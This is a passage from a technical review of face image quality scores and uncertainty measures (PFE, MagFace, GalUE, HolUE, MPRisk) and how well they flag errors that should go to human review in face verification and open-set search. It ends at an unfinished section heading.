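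*Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (PFE; Shi and Jain, 2019) gives each image a mean $\mu$, which is the ordinary embedding, and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the uncertainty in each dimension. When Shi and Jain reconstructed faces from several embeddings of a poor picture, the thick eyebrows visible in the picture stayed the same, while the shape of the eyes varied. PFE freezes an existing matcher and trains a small extra module on pairs of pictures of the same person, so it works with matchers already in use.

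Embeddings of length one lie on a sphere, and a later method called SCF, for "spherical confidence", places the distribution there:

$$p(z\mid x)\propto e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot z} .$$

The concentration $\kappa$ is a single number for the whole image. When $\kappa$ is zero, the probability is spread evenly over the sphere, and when it is large, most of the probability lies close to $\mu$. The clouds in Bayesian Ensemble Averaging have a concentration of the same kind.

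All five methods are several years old. A newer one, CR-FIQA, predicts how close an image's embedding will be to the centre of its own person's cluster, relative to the centre of the nearest other person's cluster. Another, eDifFIQA, is a fast network that imitates a slower method, which uses an image generator to test how stable an embedding is. Atzori and colleagues compared many such methods on public face collections. The table shows the area under the error-versus-discard curve for the ArcFace matcher at a false match rate of one in a thousand, averaged over six collections. This area is roughly the miss rate averaged over all discard levels, so lower is better.

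| Method | What it measures | Average area |
|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | general picture quality, for any subject | 0.064 |
| PFE | predicted variance of the embedding | 0.047 |
| MagFace | length of the raw embedding | 0.025 |
| SER-FIQ | stability under dropout | 0.024 |
| CR-FIQA (large version) | closeness to the right person relative to the nearest other | 0.024 |
| eDifFIQA (large version) | stability under changes made by an image generator | 0.022 |

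Methods designed for faces clearly beat general image-quality methods, but the newest entry improves on SER-FIQ, from 2020, by less than a tenth. The averages exclude XQLFW, the dataset with artificially degraded images, where the methods differ more. On XQLFW, MagFace's area is 0.40 and eDifFIQA's is 0.19.

Atzori and colleagues' own method uses a transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others. They add an element that gathers information from every patch and learns to predict CR-FIQA's measure. The method often ranks in the top three, though CR-FIQA and eDifFIQA often have better averages. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) builds quality into the matcher's training and reports results among the best on four collections. It measures the area under only part of the curve, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table,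 but that area is more than twenty times as large on XQLFW (0.137) as on the easy LFW (0.006). *FROQ* (2025) still compared its method with SER-FIQ, MagFace and PCNet, among others, so the older methods remain serious competition.

### A standard and a public test

An agency that wants to defer cases based on image quality needs a score that means the same thing across suppliers. ISO/IEC 29794-5, published in April 2025, is the international standard for face image quality. According to *Face Image Quality Assessment*, a page that collects material on the standard, it defines a unified quality score from 0 to 100 that should predict recognition performance, and separate components such as focus, pose and whether the eyes are open. A photographer can use the components to see what to fix. Biometric Update's *Biometric face image quality standard draft released along with assessment tool* names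 passport enrolment and the kiosks at EU borders as the standard's applications. In both settings a person can be photographed again, which is seldom an option for police working with security camera footage.

(One component can confuse readers of the uncertainty literature. In a draft of the standard that Grother presented in 2022, dynamic range is 12.5 times the entropy of the picture's grey levels. High entropy of this kind is good, because it means that the picture has many shades. It has nothing to do with the predictive entropy of an ensemble.)

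Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ) is the standard's free reference software. Its unified score comes from an algorithm by the company secunet (Yang, 2025, *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*). *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) tested OFIQ and a version of ViT-FIQA on face pictures compressed to about a kilobyte. With both, discarding more of the low-quality pictures reduced misses. OFIQ did better on colour pictures and ViT-FIQA on grey ones, so the free tool is competitive with recent research methods.

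NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests image quality algorithms on photographs from border crossings. The main test compares webcam pictures taken at arrival with good visa-style portraits of the same people. It sets the threshold so that 15 accurate matchers miss 1% of the genuine pairs on average. It then discards the 1% or 5% of webcam pictures with the lowest quality scores and counts the misses again. A perfect quality algorithm would remove every miss with the first 1%.

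Daon's vendor page *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* reports that in August 2025 the company's algorithm cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.30% by discarding 5% of pictures, the best result of 56 entries on that measure. Suppose 100,000 people arrive, each is compared once, and anyone whose picture is discarded goes to a manual check. Without quality control, the matcher misses 1,000 of them. Discarding 5,000 pictures leaves 285 misses among the other 95,000, so 715 of the discarded pictures would have failed and 4,285 would have matched. Even the top-ranked algorithm therefore sends about seven people to a manual check for every miss it catches.

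That ratio may be acceptable at an airport, but the test conditions favour the algorithms. NIST found that they are better at identifying the very worst pictures than at sorting moderately bad ones. NIST also has a harder set, which compares pictures from unattended kiosks with the arrival webcam pictures, and Yang reports that algorithms do worse on it. Surveillance footage would probably be harder still. Progress is slow here too. In September 2025, Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reported that entries from 2022 and 2023 were still among the top five in several categories.

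These are all verification tests, but *AFID* (2026) tested search, using fingerprints. It searched marks of the kind found at crime scenes against a gallery extended to 10,000, with no threshold, and counted how often the right finger failed to come first. Discarding the worst 20% of marks by quality cut that error from 32.4% to 22.0% on one collection, and a perfect quality score would have cut it to 15.5%. One of the two components of its quality score is the length of the embedding, as in MagFace. Poor face probes also make the right person less likely to come first, so discarding them should reduce this error in face search too, though only for people who are in the gallery.

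### Lookalikes and strangers

NIST's 2018 specification defines a quality score as $Q=F(X)$, where $X$ is one image, so the score does not depend on the gallery. If a sharp photograph of a man has a quality score of 95, it keeps that score whichever gallery is searched, but the risk of naming the wrong person is small if the gallery contains him, larger if it does not, and very large if it contains only his twin brother.

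Developers also train and test quality algorithms almost entirely on genuine pairs, meaning two pictures of the same person. PCNet and the PFE module learn from such pairs. NIST uses the false negatives of its 15 matchers as the ground truth that quality scores should predict, and Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* that the test of the unified score uses only genuine pairs. Ngan (2021), also of NIST, places quality problems in the left tail of the genuine scores, where true matches score too low. A top rank in NIST's test is therefore evidence that an algorithm predicts false negatives, but the test doesn't measure whether it predicts false acceptances.

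For false acceptances, higher image quality can mean a higher risk of error. Cuellar and colleagues found that false positives peaked when images were close to their original quality. Suppose 10,000 searches for people who are not enrolled produce 30 false matches, all from the sharper half of the probes. If the system defers the blurrier half to human reviewers, all 30 false matches remain among the 5,000 searches it still decides, and its false match rate rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. The reviewers check the other 5,000 searches without catching any of the false matches that could lead to a wrongful arrest.

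Quality does catch one kind of false match, which comes from a defect in both pictures. Shi and Jain looked at the highest-scoring pairs of different people in IJB-A, a predecessor of IJB-C, and found that the pictures were all poor. When they changed the score to account for uncertainty, many of the unreadable pairs dropped from the top, leaving mostly lookalikes in sharp pictures with clear features. Grother adds that bright reflections on the skin may also cause false positives, which a quality component for lighting might detect.

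A quality score can also treat groups unequally. Grother notes that dark skin is harder to photograph well, and that enough underexposure leads to a failed detection or a missed match. A system that sends low-quality images to manual review would then send darker-skinned people there more often. This is mostly an inconvenience if the reviewers are accurate, but otherwise these people bear more of the reviewers' errors.

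### A weight that every member shares

Quality might do more as a weight inside an ensemble than as a separate signal. The simplest version gives the probe a quality $q$ and weights the score $s_m$ of each of the $M$ matchers by it. A weighted average divides by the sum of the weights, so

$$\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} q\,s_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} q}=\frac{q\sum_m s_m}{Mq}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m .$$

If every matcher's score is weighted by the same image quality $q$, then $q$ cancels out of the weighted average, so the weight complicates the system without changing its answers. For example, three matchers that score a candidate 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 average 0.4 whether $q$ is 0.9 or 0.1. The same holds for averaged probabilities, and for any entropy or mutual information computed from them.

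Giving each matcher its own weight is one way to make the weighting affect the result. If only one matcher was trained on low-resolution faces, a blurred probe should shift the balance towards it. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the average in the example becomes 0.44. Bayesian Ensemble Averaging uses separate weights, since each network estimates its own concentration. The gain depends on how differently the members respond to the defect. If blur halves every member's concentration, the common factor cancels as before and the direction of the combined embedding stays the same.

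Quality can also flatten the probabilities before the ensemble combines them. In the earlier example, a matcher that scores Adam 0.40 and Ben 0.35 gives Adam a probability of 96% at a scaling constant $\kappa$ of 64. Multiplying the constant by a quality of 0.25 lowers it to 16 and Adam's probability to 69%. Adam is still the answer, but the entropy rises from 0.17 to 0.62, which could trigger a deferral.

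However, flattening lowers mutual information. For five such matchers, split three to two between Adam and Ben, the same change in the constant cuts it from 0.51 to 0.07. The matchers appear to disagree less when the picture is poorer, so a system that defers on mutual information would defer less often on bad pictures. Flattening therefore only makes sense with a signal that measures total uncertainty.

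### Weighting pictures and features

Weights do not cancel when the system pools several pictures of one person, because each picture has its own. In PFE, the weight is the precision, which is one divided by the variance. For $n$ pictures and a single dimension of the embedding,

$$\hat\mu=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma_i^2}\,\mu_i,\qquad \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} .$$

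A sharp frame with a variance of 0.1 has a precision of 10, and a blurred one with a variance of 0.4 has a precision of 2.5. The sharp frame therefore gets 80% of the weight, and the pooled variance is 0.08, lower than that of either frame. The weights can differ between dimensions, so a frame that shows the eyebrows well but not the mouth can count for more in the dimensions it determines well.

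PCNet gives each picture a single weight, its predicted confidence. Xie and colleagues tested this on sets of pictures from IJB-C. At a false match rate of one in a million, a plain average matched 61.0% of genuine pairs and the weighted average matched 69.3%. At one in 100,000, the figures were 74.2% and 80.3%, and at one in 100 they were 95.8% and 97.0%. The gain is largest where the threshold is strictest. Xie and colleagues explain that a plain average lets poor pictures distort the combined embedding and cause false matches, which force the threshold up.

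Shi and Jain also change how the matcher compares two embeddings. Their mutual likelihood score estimates how likely it is that both images have the same underlying features. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$s(x,y)=-\frac12\sum_{l}\left(\frac{d_l^2}{v_l}+\ln v_l\right),$$

where $l$ runs over the dimensions, $d_l$ is the difference between the two images' means in dimension $l$, and $v_l$ is the sum of their variances there. The first term counts a difference for less when either image is uncertain about that dimension. The second is a penalty for uncertainty itself. The table gives the contribution of one dimension when both images have a variance of 0.01 (sharp) or 0.25 (blurred).

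| Difference between the means | Both sharp | Both blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | −0.29 | 0.26 |

Two blurred images can never score high, even if their embeddings are identical, so a shared defect raises their score less. A moderate difference between them also cannot produce a very low score, because blurred images are weak evidence for or against a match.

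This had a large effect in search. Shi and Jain used surveillance videos as probes and single good pictures as the gallery, both from IJB-S, a collection of 202 people. The last two columns show the share of enrolled people the search found at two threshold settings.

| Method | Right person ranked first | Found at an FPIR of 1% | Found at an FPIR of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of frames, cosine | 50.0% | 7.2% | 19.1% |
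| Weighted average of frames, cosine | 53.4% | 10.5% | 22.9% |
| Weighted average, mutual likelihood score | 50.2% | 31.9% | 35.3% |

The new score ranked the right person first no more often than the plain average did, but at an FPIR of 1% it found more than four times as many people. The gallery pictures were all good, so an uncertain probe lowers every candidate's score by about the same amount. The order of candidates hardly changes, but the best candidate for an unreadable probe no longer passes the threshold. The new score therefore better indicates when to trust the top candidate, which is what deferral needs. This is probably the best evidence for using quality in a search that includes strangers. However, the matchers are from 2019 and far weaker than current ones, and when the gallery also consisted of surveillance video, even the new score found under 1% of people at the same FPIR.

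QMagFace corrects the score in a simpler way. With $q_1$ and $q_2$ the lengths of the two raw embeddings and $s$ the cosine, the corrected score is

$$\hat s=s+\min(0,\ \beta s-\alpha)\cdot\min(q_1,q_2) .$$

For the largest model, $\alpha$ is 0.077 and $\beta$ is 0.126, so the correction is zero for any cosine above about 0.61. Below that, it lowers the score, and does so more for good pictures than for poor ones. A cosine of 0.40 drops to −0.14 if the shorter of the two embeddings has a length of 20, and to −0.41 if it has a length of 30. Two good pictures of the same person should score higher than 0.40, so a middling score between them is evidence of different people. If either picture is poor, its quality may explain the score instead.

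This makes QMagFace more lenient towards poor pictures than the plain cosine. Terhörst and colleagues argue that high scores can be left alone because only two good pictures can produce one. Experiments by Shi and Jain and by Deng and colleagues contradict this by showing that pictures of different people with the same defect can score very high. QMagFace would let such a pair through at 0.65 without correction, while the mutual likelihood score would penalise it.

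The gains are also small. With the largest model, accuracy rose from 83.90% to 83.95% on XQLFW and from 98.36% to 98.74% on a test that compares frontal with profile pictures. With the smallest model, accuracy on XQLFW fell by about one percentage point. The team also says the benefit shrinks at very low false match rates, such as one in ten million. Searches of large galleries need rates at least that low.

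### Ten frames from one bad camera

The formula for pooled variance assumes the errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames from one camera show the same face at nearly the same angle, in the same light and through the same lens, so an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next.

Suppose each of $n$ frames has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two frames have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

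$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right].$$

With ten frames and a correlation of 0.8, the true variance is $0.82\,\sigma^2$, the same as for $1/0.82$, or about 1.2, independent frames. A system that assumes independence reports $0.1\,\sigma^2$, which is too low by a factor of about eight. The error grows with more frames. With a thousand, the system reports $0.001\,\sigma^2$, but the true variance is still $0.80\,\sigma^2$.

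If each of the ten frames on its own gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of Adam, a system that multiplies the ratios gets 59,049. If the errors follow bell curves, the correct ratio is $3^{1.22}$, or about 4. An investigator who hears that ten frames all point to Adam could easily make the same mistake. The variance also doesn't include any constant error, such as a lens that distorts every face in the same way, and averaging more frames won't remove it.

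Shi and Jain acknowledge that the formula depends too much on the number of frames, because video frames contain a lot of redundancy. They say that in practice they take the smallest variance in each dimension instead. Their description of the experiments refers to the original formula, though, so it is not entirely clear which rule produced the results. With ten equally good frames, the smallest variance is $\sigma^2$, slightly more cautious than the true $0.82\,\sigma^2$. When the frames differ in quality, the rule takes the most confident estimate in every dimension, so a single frame with an overconfident estimate can make the whole video look reliable.

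QMagFace has the same weakness in another form. Terhörst and colleagues found that the length of an embedding is a good indicator of how useful a single frame is, but that the quality of a pooled video does not reflect how useful the pooled embedding is. They leave a better way of combining frames to future work. An operator could estimate the correlation from videos of known people by comparing how much errors vary within one video with how much they vary between videos of the same person from different cameras. Until someone has done that for a given camera, it is safer to treat a clip as one picture of somewhat better quality.

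### Weighting and abstaining at once

A quality weight that makes an ensemble more accurate does not necessarily make it better at abstaining. Shi and Jain tested PFE's predicted uncertainty both as a signal and as a weight, but separately. In their discard test, the uncertainty identified unreliable images better than a face detector's score did, but the matching used ordinary embeddings and plain cosine similarity. Xie and colleagues also discarded single images in one experiment and weighted sets of images in another, where the system answered every case. Bayesian Ensemble Averaging comes closer to testing the two uses together, because it reports both the accuracy of its weighted ensemble and the effect of discarding the lowest-confidence images, but it does so for verification and not for search.

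Image quality should be tested as a signal and as a weight together, because weighting by quality can make it less useful as a signal. Suppose an unweighted system makes ten errors, eight on blurred probes and two on sharp ones. Deferring the blurred probes to a person catches eight of the ten. If weighting corrects six of the errors on blurred probes, the system makes only four errors, and deferring the blurred probes catches just two of them. The weighted system is more accurate, but its quality score is a worse guide to its remaining errors because the weighting has already used the same information. An operator who keeps a deferral threshold chosen before the weights were added would send people many blurred cases that the system now gets right.

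## Does entropy pick out the wrong identifications?

An image quality score cannot show whether the gallery contains a lookalike, and distance from the threshold depends only on the best score in a search. *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, 2024) proposes two methods, GalUE and HolUE, that use the probe's scores against everyone in the gallery. Both work with a single matcher, so their uncertainty comes from the image and the gallery, not from disagreement between models.

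### Probabilities over the whole gallery

GalUE turns the scores into probabilities with Bayes' rule. Before the search, it gives a probability $\beta$ to the possibility that the person is not enrolled and divides the rest equally among the $K$ gallery members. Erlygin sets $\beta$ to 0.5. The method then assumes that pictures of each gallery member have embeddings that cluster around the stored one, with the same concentration $\kappa$ for everybody, and that the embeddings of unenrolled people are equally likely to point in any direction. After some rearrangement, Bayes' rule gives

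$$P_c=\frac{e^{\kappa(s_c-\tau)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\kappa(s_j-\tau)}},\qquad P_0=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\kappa(s_j-\tau)}},$$

where $s_c$ is the probe's similarity to gallery member $c$, $P_c$ is the probability that the probe shows that person, and $P_0$ is the probability that the person is not enrolled. The threshold $\tau$ follows from $\kappa$, $\beta$ and $K$. Erlygin proves that choosing the most probable option gives exactly the same answers as the usual threshold rule, so GalUE changes only the confidence. It amounts to adding a "not in the gallery" option with a fixed score of $\tau$.

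Suppose $\kappa$ is 40, the threshold is 0.30, and Adam scores 0.35 while everybody else scores too low to matter. Adam gets a probability of 88%, and "not enrolled" gets 12%. If Ben also scores 0.35, Adam and Ben get 47% each and "not enrolled" gets 6%. Adam's score is 0.05 above the threshold both times, so distance gives both cases the same confidence. GalUE's confidence is the highest probability, which drops from 88% to 47%.

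Erlygin also tried the entropy of these probabilities in place of the highest probability, and it "provided no improvements". This is the most direct published answer to whether entropy helps in face search, but it is a single sentence with no figures.

GalUE cannot detect that a probe is unreadable. If a blurred picture of an enrolled man scores only 0.10 against his own mugshot, and no other enrolled person scores higher, GalUE gives "not enrolled" a probability of more than 99.9%. The system then wrongly rejects him with very little estimated uncertainty.

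### Adding image quality

HolUE tries to fix this by adding the output of SCF, which predicts how precisely an image determines its embedding. It treats "not enrolled" as a continuous range of possible people, each with their own position among the embeddings. A sharp picture of a stranger narrows this range to a small region, while a blurred picture of anyone leaves it wide. Without this change, spreading the blurred man's embedding over a wider area would not help, because nearly all of that area is far from everybody in the gallery and would still indicate "not enrolled".

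The method then measures how far the search has moved the probabilities from their starting values, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or information gain. It has one part for the gallery and one for unenrolled people:

$$\text{KL}_1=\sum_{c=1}^{K}P_c\ln\frac{P_c}{(1-\beta)/K},\qquad \text{KL}_2\approx P_0\,\ln\frac{p(\mu_x\mid x)}{p(\mu_x)} .$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the probe's embedding. The ratio in the second part compares the density that SCF predicts at $\mu_x$ for this image with the density over all possible people, so it grows as the image gets sharper. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026) applied HolUE to text in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, and explain that they use the divergence because it is well defined for a mixture of separate names and a continuous range. If all $N$ options start out equally likely, the information gain is $\ln N-H$, where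 $H$ is the entropy, so ranking cases by low information gain is the same as ranking them by high entropy.

HolUE rescales each of the two parts with averages from a validation set, then combines them into a confidence using a small neural network trained on labelled errors, rather than simply adding them. On IJB-C, HolUE reached a PRR of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.87 at an FPIR of 5%, 10% and 20%, while the sum of the rescaled parts reached only 0.52, 0.26 and 0.47. Much of HolUE's success therefore comes from training the network on errors, not from information gain itself.

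In a small demonstration, Erlygin enrolled two people and searched with images that blended their faces. GalUE and HolUE assigned their highest uncertainty to most of the evenly blended images. SCF's uncertainty mainly reflected hair that covered part of one woman's face, because SCF does not use the gallery.

### Why entropy can put cases in the wrong order

Erlygin and colleagues later argued that information gain is the wrong basis for deferral. It measures how much information the search provides about all possible answers, while deferral depends on the chance that the answer the system gives is wrong.

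| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5 for each of two people | 0.7 for one person, 0.01 for each of thirty others |
| Entropy | 0.69 | 1.63 |
| Chance that the top name is wrong | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A system that defers by entropy sends B to review before A, although A is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a system has ten searches like A and ten like B, and its reviewers have time for ten. If it defers by entropy, the reviewers get the B searches, and about five wrong names remain among the A searches. If it defers by the chance of error, the reviewers get the A searches, and about three wrong names remain among the B searches.

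The two rankings can disagree whenever there are three or more possible answers, and a large gallery makes the disagreement worse. If the top name has probability $p$ and $n$ other people share the rest equally, the entropy is

$$H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln n .$$

The last term grows with the number of people who share the remaining probability, but the chance of error stays at $1-p$. If the top name has a probability of 90% and a million other people share the remaining 10%, the entropy is 1.71. The system would therefore defer this case before search A, even though the top name in search A is as likely to be wrong as right.

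Entropy is the expected value of the log loss, which penalises a system by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the true answer. That suits a system that passes all its probabilities on to someone else, but a face search that names one person is either right or wrong, so entropy is not the right measure for it. Bickford Smith and colleagues and *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) both let the loss determine the measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares log loss, right-or-wrong loss and Brier loss in selective prediction.

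Search adds two complications. When the system rejects a probe, $\text{KL}_1$ still depends on how the leftover probability divides between Adam and Ben, which has no bearing on whether the rejection is right. The meaning of a high $\text{KL}_2$ also depends on the decision. It suggests a clear picture of somebody outside the gallery, so a rejection is probably right, but if the system has named the person, it suggests a false acceptance.

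Erlygin and colleagues tested raw information gain using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct decision. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. Raw information gain had 0.45 on IJB-C, slightly worse than chance. This doesn't show that every form of entropy is useless, since the score they tested mixes image quality with the probabilities over names. The entropy of those probabilities alone would probably do much better, since Erlygin had found that it did not improve on the highest probability, which is a good signal.

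### Scoring the decision itself

MPRisk, the alternative that Erlygin and colleagues propose, keeps the probabilities and changes what it computes from them. Its four components are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{if the system names } \hat c:\quad & r_{\text{FA}}=P_0, && r_{\text{ID}}=\sum_{j\ne\hat c}P_j,\\
\text{if it answers "not in the gallery"}:\quad & r_{\text{FR}}=1-P_0, && r_{\text{NS}}=P_0\,\mathcal N_0 .
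\end{aligned}
$$

The first three are the risks of a false acceptance, a misidentification and a false rejection. In the example where Adam and Ben both score 0.35, naming Adam carries a false-acceptance risk of 6% and a misidentification risk of 47%. If Ben is not a plausible match, the false-acceptance risk is 12% and the misidentification risk is practically zero.

The fourth component penalizes rejections that do not point to any particular unknown person. It is meant for cases like the blurred man, whose false-rejection risk is close to zero because $P_0$ is close to one. The factor $\mathcal N_0$, called non-specificity, is roughly the share of all possible directions in which the true embedding might lie. If the picture narrowed the embedding down to a hundredth of these directions, all equally likely, $\mathcal N_0$ would be 0.01. It approaches 1 for a picture that reveals nothing.

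MPRisk adds this penalty, with its own weight, to the weighted sum of error risks described earlier. A random search finds the four weights that give the highest PRR on validation data.

The penalty is an appealing idea, but it contributes little on faces. Without it, the tuned score had a PRR of 0.76, 0.84 and 0.90 on IJB-C at the three settings. With it, the last figure rose to 0.91 and the other two stayed the same. In the equal-weight version, it made no difference to two decimal places. The geometry may explain why. For embeddings of 512 numbers and a concentration of 100, which is modest, $\mathcal N_0$ comes out below one in a million, so the penalty is tiny unless the picture is extraordinarily poor or the weight is enormous. (One of the paper's significance tests lists a gain of 0.16 over "no $r_{\text{NS}}$", but that comparison sets the tuned score against an untuned one. The gain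 comes from the tuning.)

### Results on faces

The PRR values below come from the MPRisk paper. Every row uses the same matcher and decisions, and the rows differ only in the order in which the system would defer cases.

| Signal on IJB-C | FPIR 5% | FPIR 10% | FPIR 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality (SCF) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Distance from the threshold | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Highest probability | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
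| GalUE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Information gain, linear combination | −0.67 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| Information gain, learned curve (HolUE) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| MPRisk, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| MPRisk, tuned weights | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| MPRisk with information gain | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

"Highest probability" works much like GalUE, except that Erlygin and colleagues fitted its scaling constant on validation data. Neither improves much on distance from the threshold. Taking the runner-up into account should help with misidentifications, but whether these signals detect an error seems to depend mostly on how close the best score is to the threshold.

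The linear combination uses the best fixed weights, positive or negative, that the search found for the two parts of the information gain, but it still falls below zero at two of the three settings. HolUE gets good results from the same two numbers because its learned curve can count a value as a sign of a correct identification in one range and of an error in another. Information gain therefore contains useful evidence about errors, but an operator cannot use its raw values to rank identifications by their risk of error.

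Erlygin and colleagues got even better results by adding the linear information-gain score to tuned MPRisk, even though information gain alone is worse than random at the two stricter settings. The combination had the highest PRR at all three settings on IJB-C and at nine of the twelve settings across their image and voice collections. It probably helps because MPRisk ignores image quality whenever the system names someone, and information gain partly accounts for it. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this improvement, and the combination has more weights to tune than MPRisk alone.

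At the strictest setting, an FPIR of 5%, tuned MPRisk and HolUE both reach 0.76. The highest probability, which needs labelled errors only to set its scaling constant, reaches 0.74. Erlygin and colleagues resampled the probes and found a 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.03 for the difference between MPRisk and HolUE, so neither is clearly better. They did not test faces at an FPIR close to NIST's 0.3%.

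### Which errors each signal catches

PRR combines all types of error in one score. Erlygin and colleagues also computed the AUROC for each type on IJB-C, at an FPIR of 5%.

| Signal | False acceptance | Misidentification | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality (SCF) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Distance from the threshold | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Highest probability | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
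| HolUE | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| MPRisk, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| MPRisk, tuned weights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Image quality is little better than chance at catching false acceptances, perhaps because a stranger's clear photograph can resemble someone in the gallery. It catches misidentifications very well, which fits the finding that blur makes the right person rank below the best wrong match. Distance from the threshold catches most false acceptances because strangers who are accepted tend to pass it only narrowly.

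Tuned MPRisk is excellent at finding both errors that give an investigator a wrong name. It is worse than plain distance, and slightly worse than image quality, at finding false rejections, the error its fourth component was meant to detect. This is because the weights were tuned to maximise a single score, which on this collection meant missing some false rejections to catch more wrong names. A police force mainly concerned about wrongful arrests might prefer that trade-off, but a search for a missing child could require the opposite. Erlygin and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to the costs of each use, but have not yet tested this.

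Tuning can also make the score much worse at detecting a rare type of error. In one of their text collections, questions from Yahoo Answers, almost all errors are false rejections. Tuning raised MPRisk's AUROC for false rejections there to 0.90 but lowered it for false acceptances to 0.20, so the tuned score ranked the rare false acceptances among the system's most trustworthy decisions.

Police searches could resemble this case more than they resemble IJB-C at an FPIR of 20%. With a strict threshold and poor probes, a face search mostly misses people and seldom identifies the wrong person. If an agency tuned the weights on such searches to maximise overall accuracy, it might get a signal that detects misses well but fails to detect the false acceptances that can get an innocent person arrested. To avoid this, the agency would have to penalise false acceptances heavily from the start.

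### How solid the comparison is

MPRisk's lead over HolUE depends on which HolUE figures one uses. Erlygin's 2024 paper and the MPRisk paper both report PRR for HolUE on the same two face collections, but their results differ a lot.

| Collection and FPIR | HolUE, 2024 paper | HolUE, MPRisk paper | MPRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-C, 5% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| IJB-C, 10% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| IJB-C, 20% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
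| IJB-B, 5% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| IJB-B, 10% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| IJB-B, 20% | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

By the 2024 paper's figures, HolUE beats MPRisk on both collections at the strictest setting. At 20%, MPRisk's lead shrinks from 0.18 to 0.04 on IJB-C and from 0.24 to 0.05 on IJB-B. The test seems to have changed very little between the papers, since the scores for distance from the threshold on IJB-C are 0.74, 0.73 and 0.66 in the 2024 paper and 0.73, 0.72 and 0.66 in the MPRisk paper. The learned part of HolUE may explain why its scores differ. The 2024 paper uses a small trained neural network for this part, while the MPRisk paper describes a simpler exponential curve for faces.

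The same thing happened with text. On DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles, the MPRisk paper reports 0.72 for MPRisk and 0.52 for HolUE as a clear win, but Erlygin and Zaytsev had reported 0.85 for HolUE at the same setting. The claim that MPRisk is the better method depends on these numbers, though the argument that information gain can rank cases wrongly does not.

Both methods also need labelled errors. For the face tests, Erlygin built a validation set from MS1MV2, a collection of web photographs that developers mostly use to train matchers. The validation set contains 3,531 people, 1,772 of them enrolled. The MPRisk weights transferred from this set to IJB-C and IJB-B, but more flexible methods did not always transfer. A small neural network that Erlygin and colleagues trained on fourteen measurements, with the same labelled errors, had a PRR of −0.70 on IJB-C at an FPIR of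 5%. A much simpler logistic model with the same inputs reached 0.70.

False acceptances also become rarer as the threshold gets stricter. Collecting 100 of them takes about 2,000 searches for unenrolled people at an FPIR of 5%, but more than 33,000 at 0.3%. An agency would have to know that none of these people were in its gallery. Erlygin and colleagues say that tuning requires validation data that match the operating point in use, and that they did not test what happens when the gallery changes, as police galleries do every day.

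The probabilities rest on assumptions that suit a benchmark better than an investigation. Under the standard setting of $\beta$, half the people searched for are unenrolled. Suppose MPRisk gives an identification a 5% risk of false acceptance, and this is accurate when half the people searched for are enrolled. If only 1% are enrolled, Bayes' rule raises the risk to 84%. The order of the cases, and therefore the PRR, may hardly change, but an operator who defers above a fixed probability would let through matches that are mostly wrong. Even after calibration, MPRisk's error probabilities on IJB-C were off by 2 percentage points on average. That is good in most contexts, but it is as large as the 2% cut-off that applies if an error is as bad as 50 reviews.

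No independent team appears to have replicated GalUE, HolUE or MPRisk on faces. All three come from the same small group in Moscow, which also designed the validation set and chose the settings. Pangelinan and colleagues note that face searches that may include unenrolled people have received little dedicated attention and have no standard protocol, which makes the absence of replications less surprising. A replication would be most useful if it used strict thresholds and reported results for clear and degraded probes separately.

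It should also include pairs of pictures with the same defect, because the model assumes that strangers' embeddings point in all directions equally often, whereas those of unreadable faces cluster together. Using the predicted spread of the embedding would not obviously help either. Erlygin and colleagues averaged the probabilities over up to 32 possible embeddings per probe, and PRR did not improve. They therefore compute the probabilities from the central embedding alone, so a blurred picture whose embedding is near Adam's counts as much as a sharp one. With the constants from the first example, a blurred stranger who scores 0.65 against an equally blurred gallery picture is assigned a false-acceptance risk of less than one in a million, so this wrong identification would be one of the last that MPRisk sends to a person.

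## Does agreement between independently trained matchers show that a match is right?

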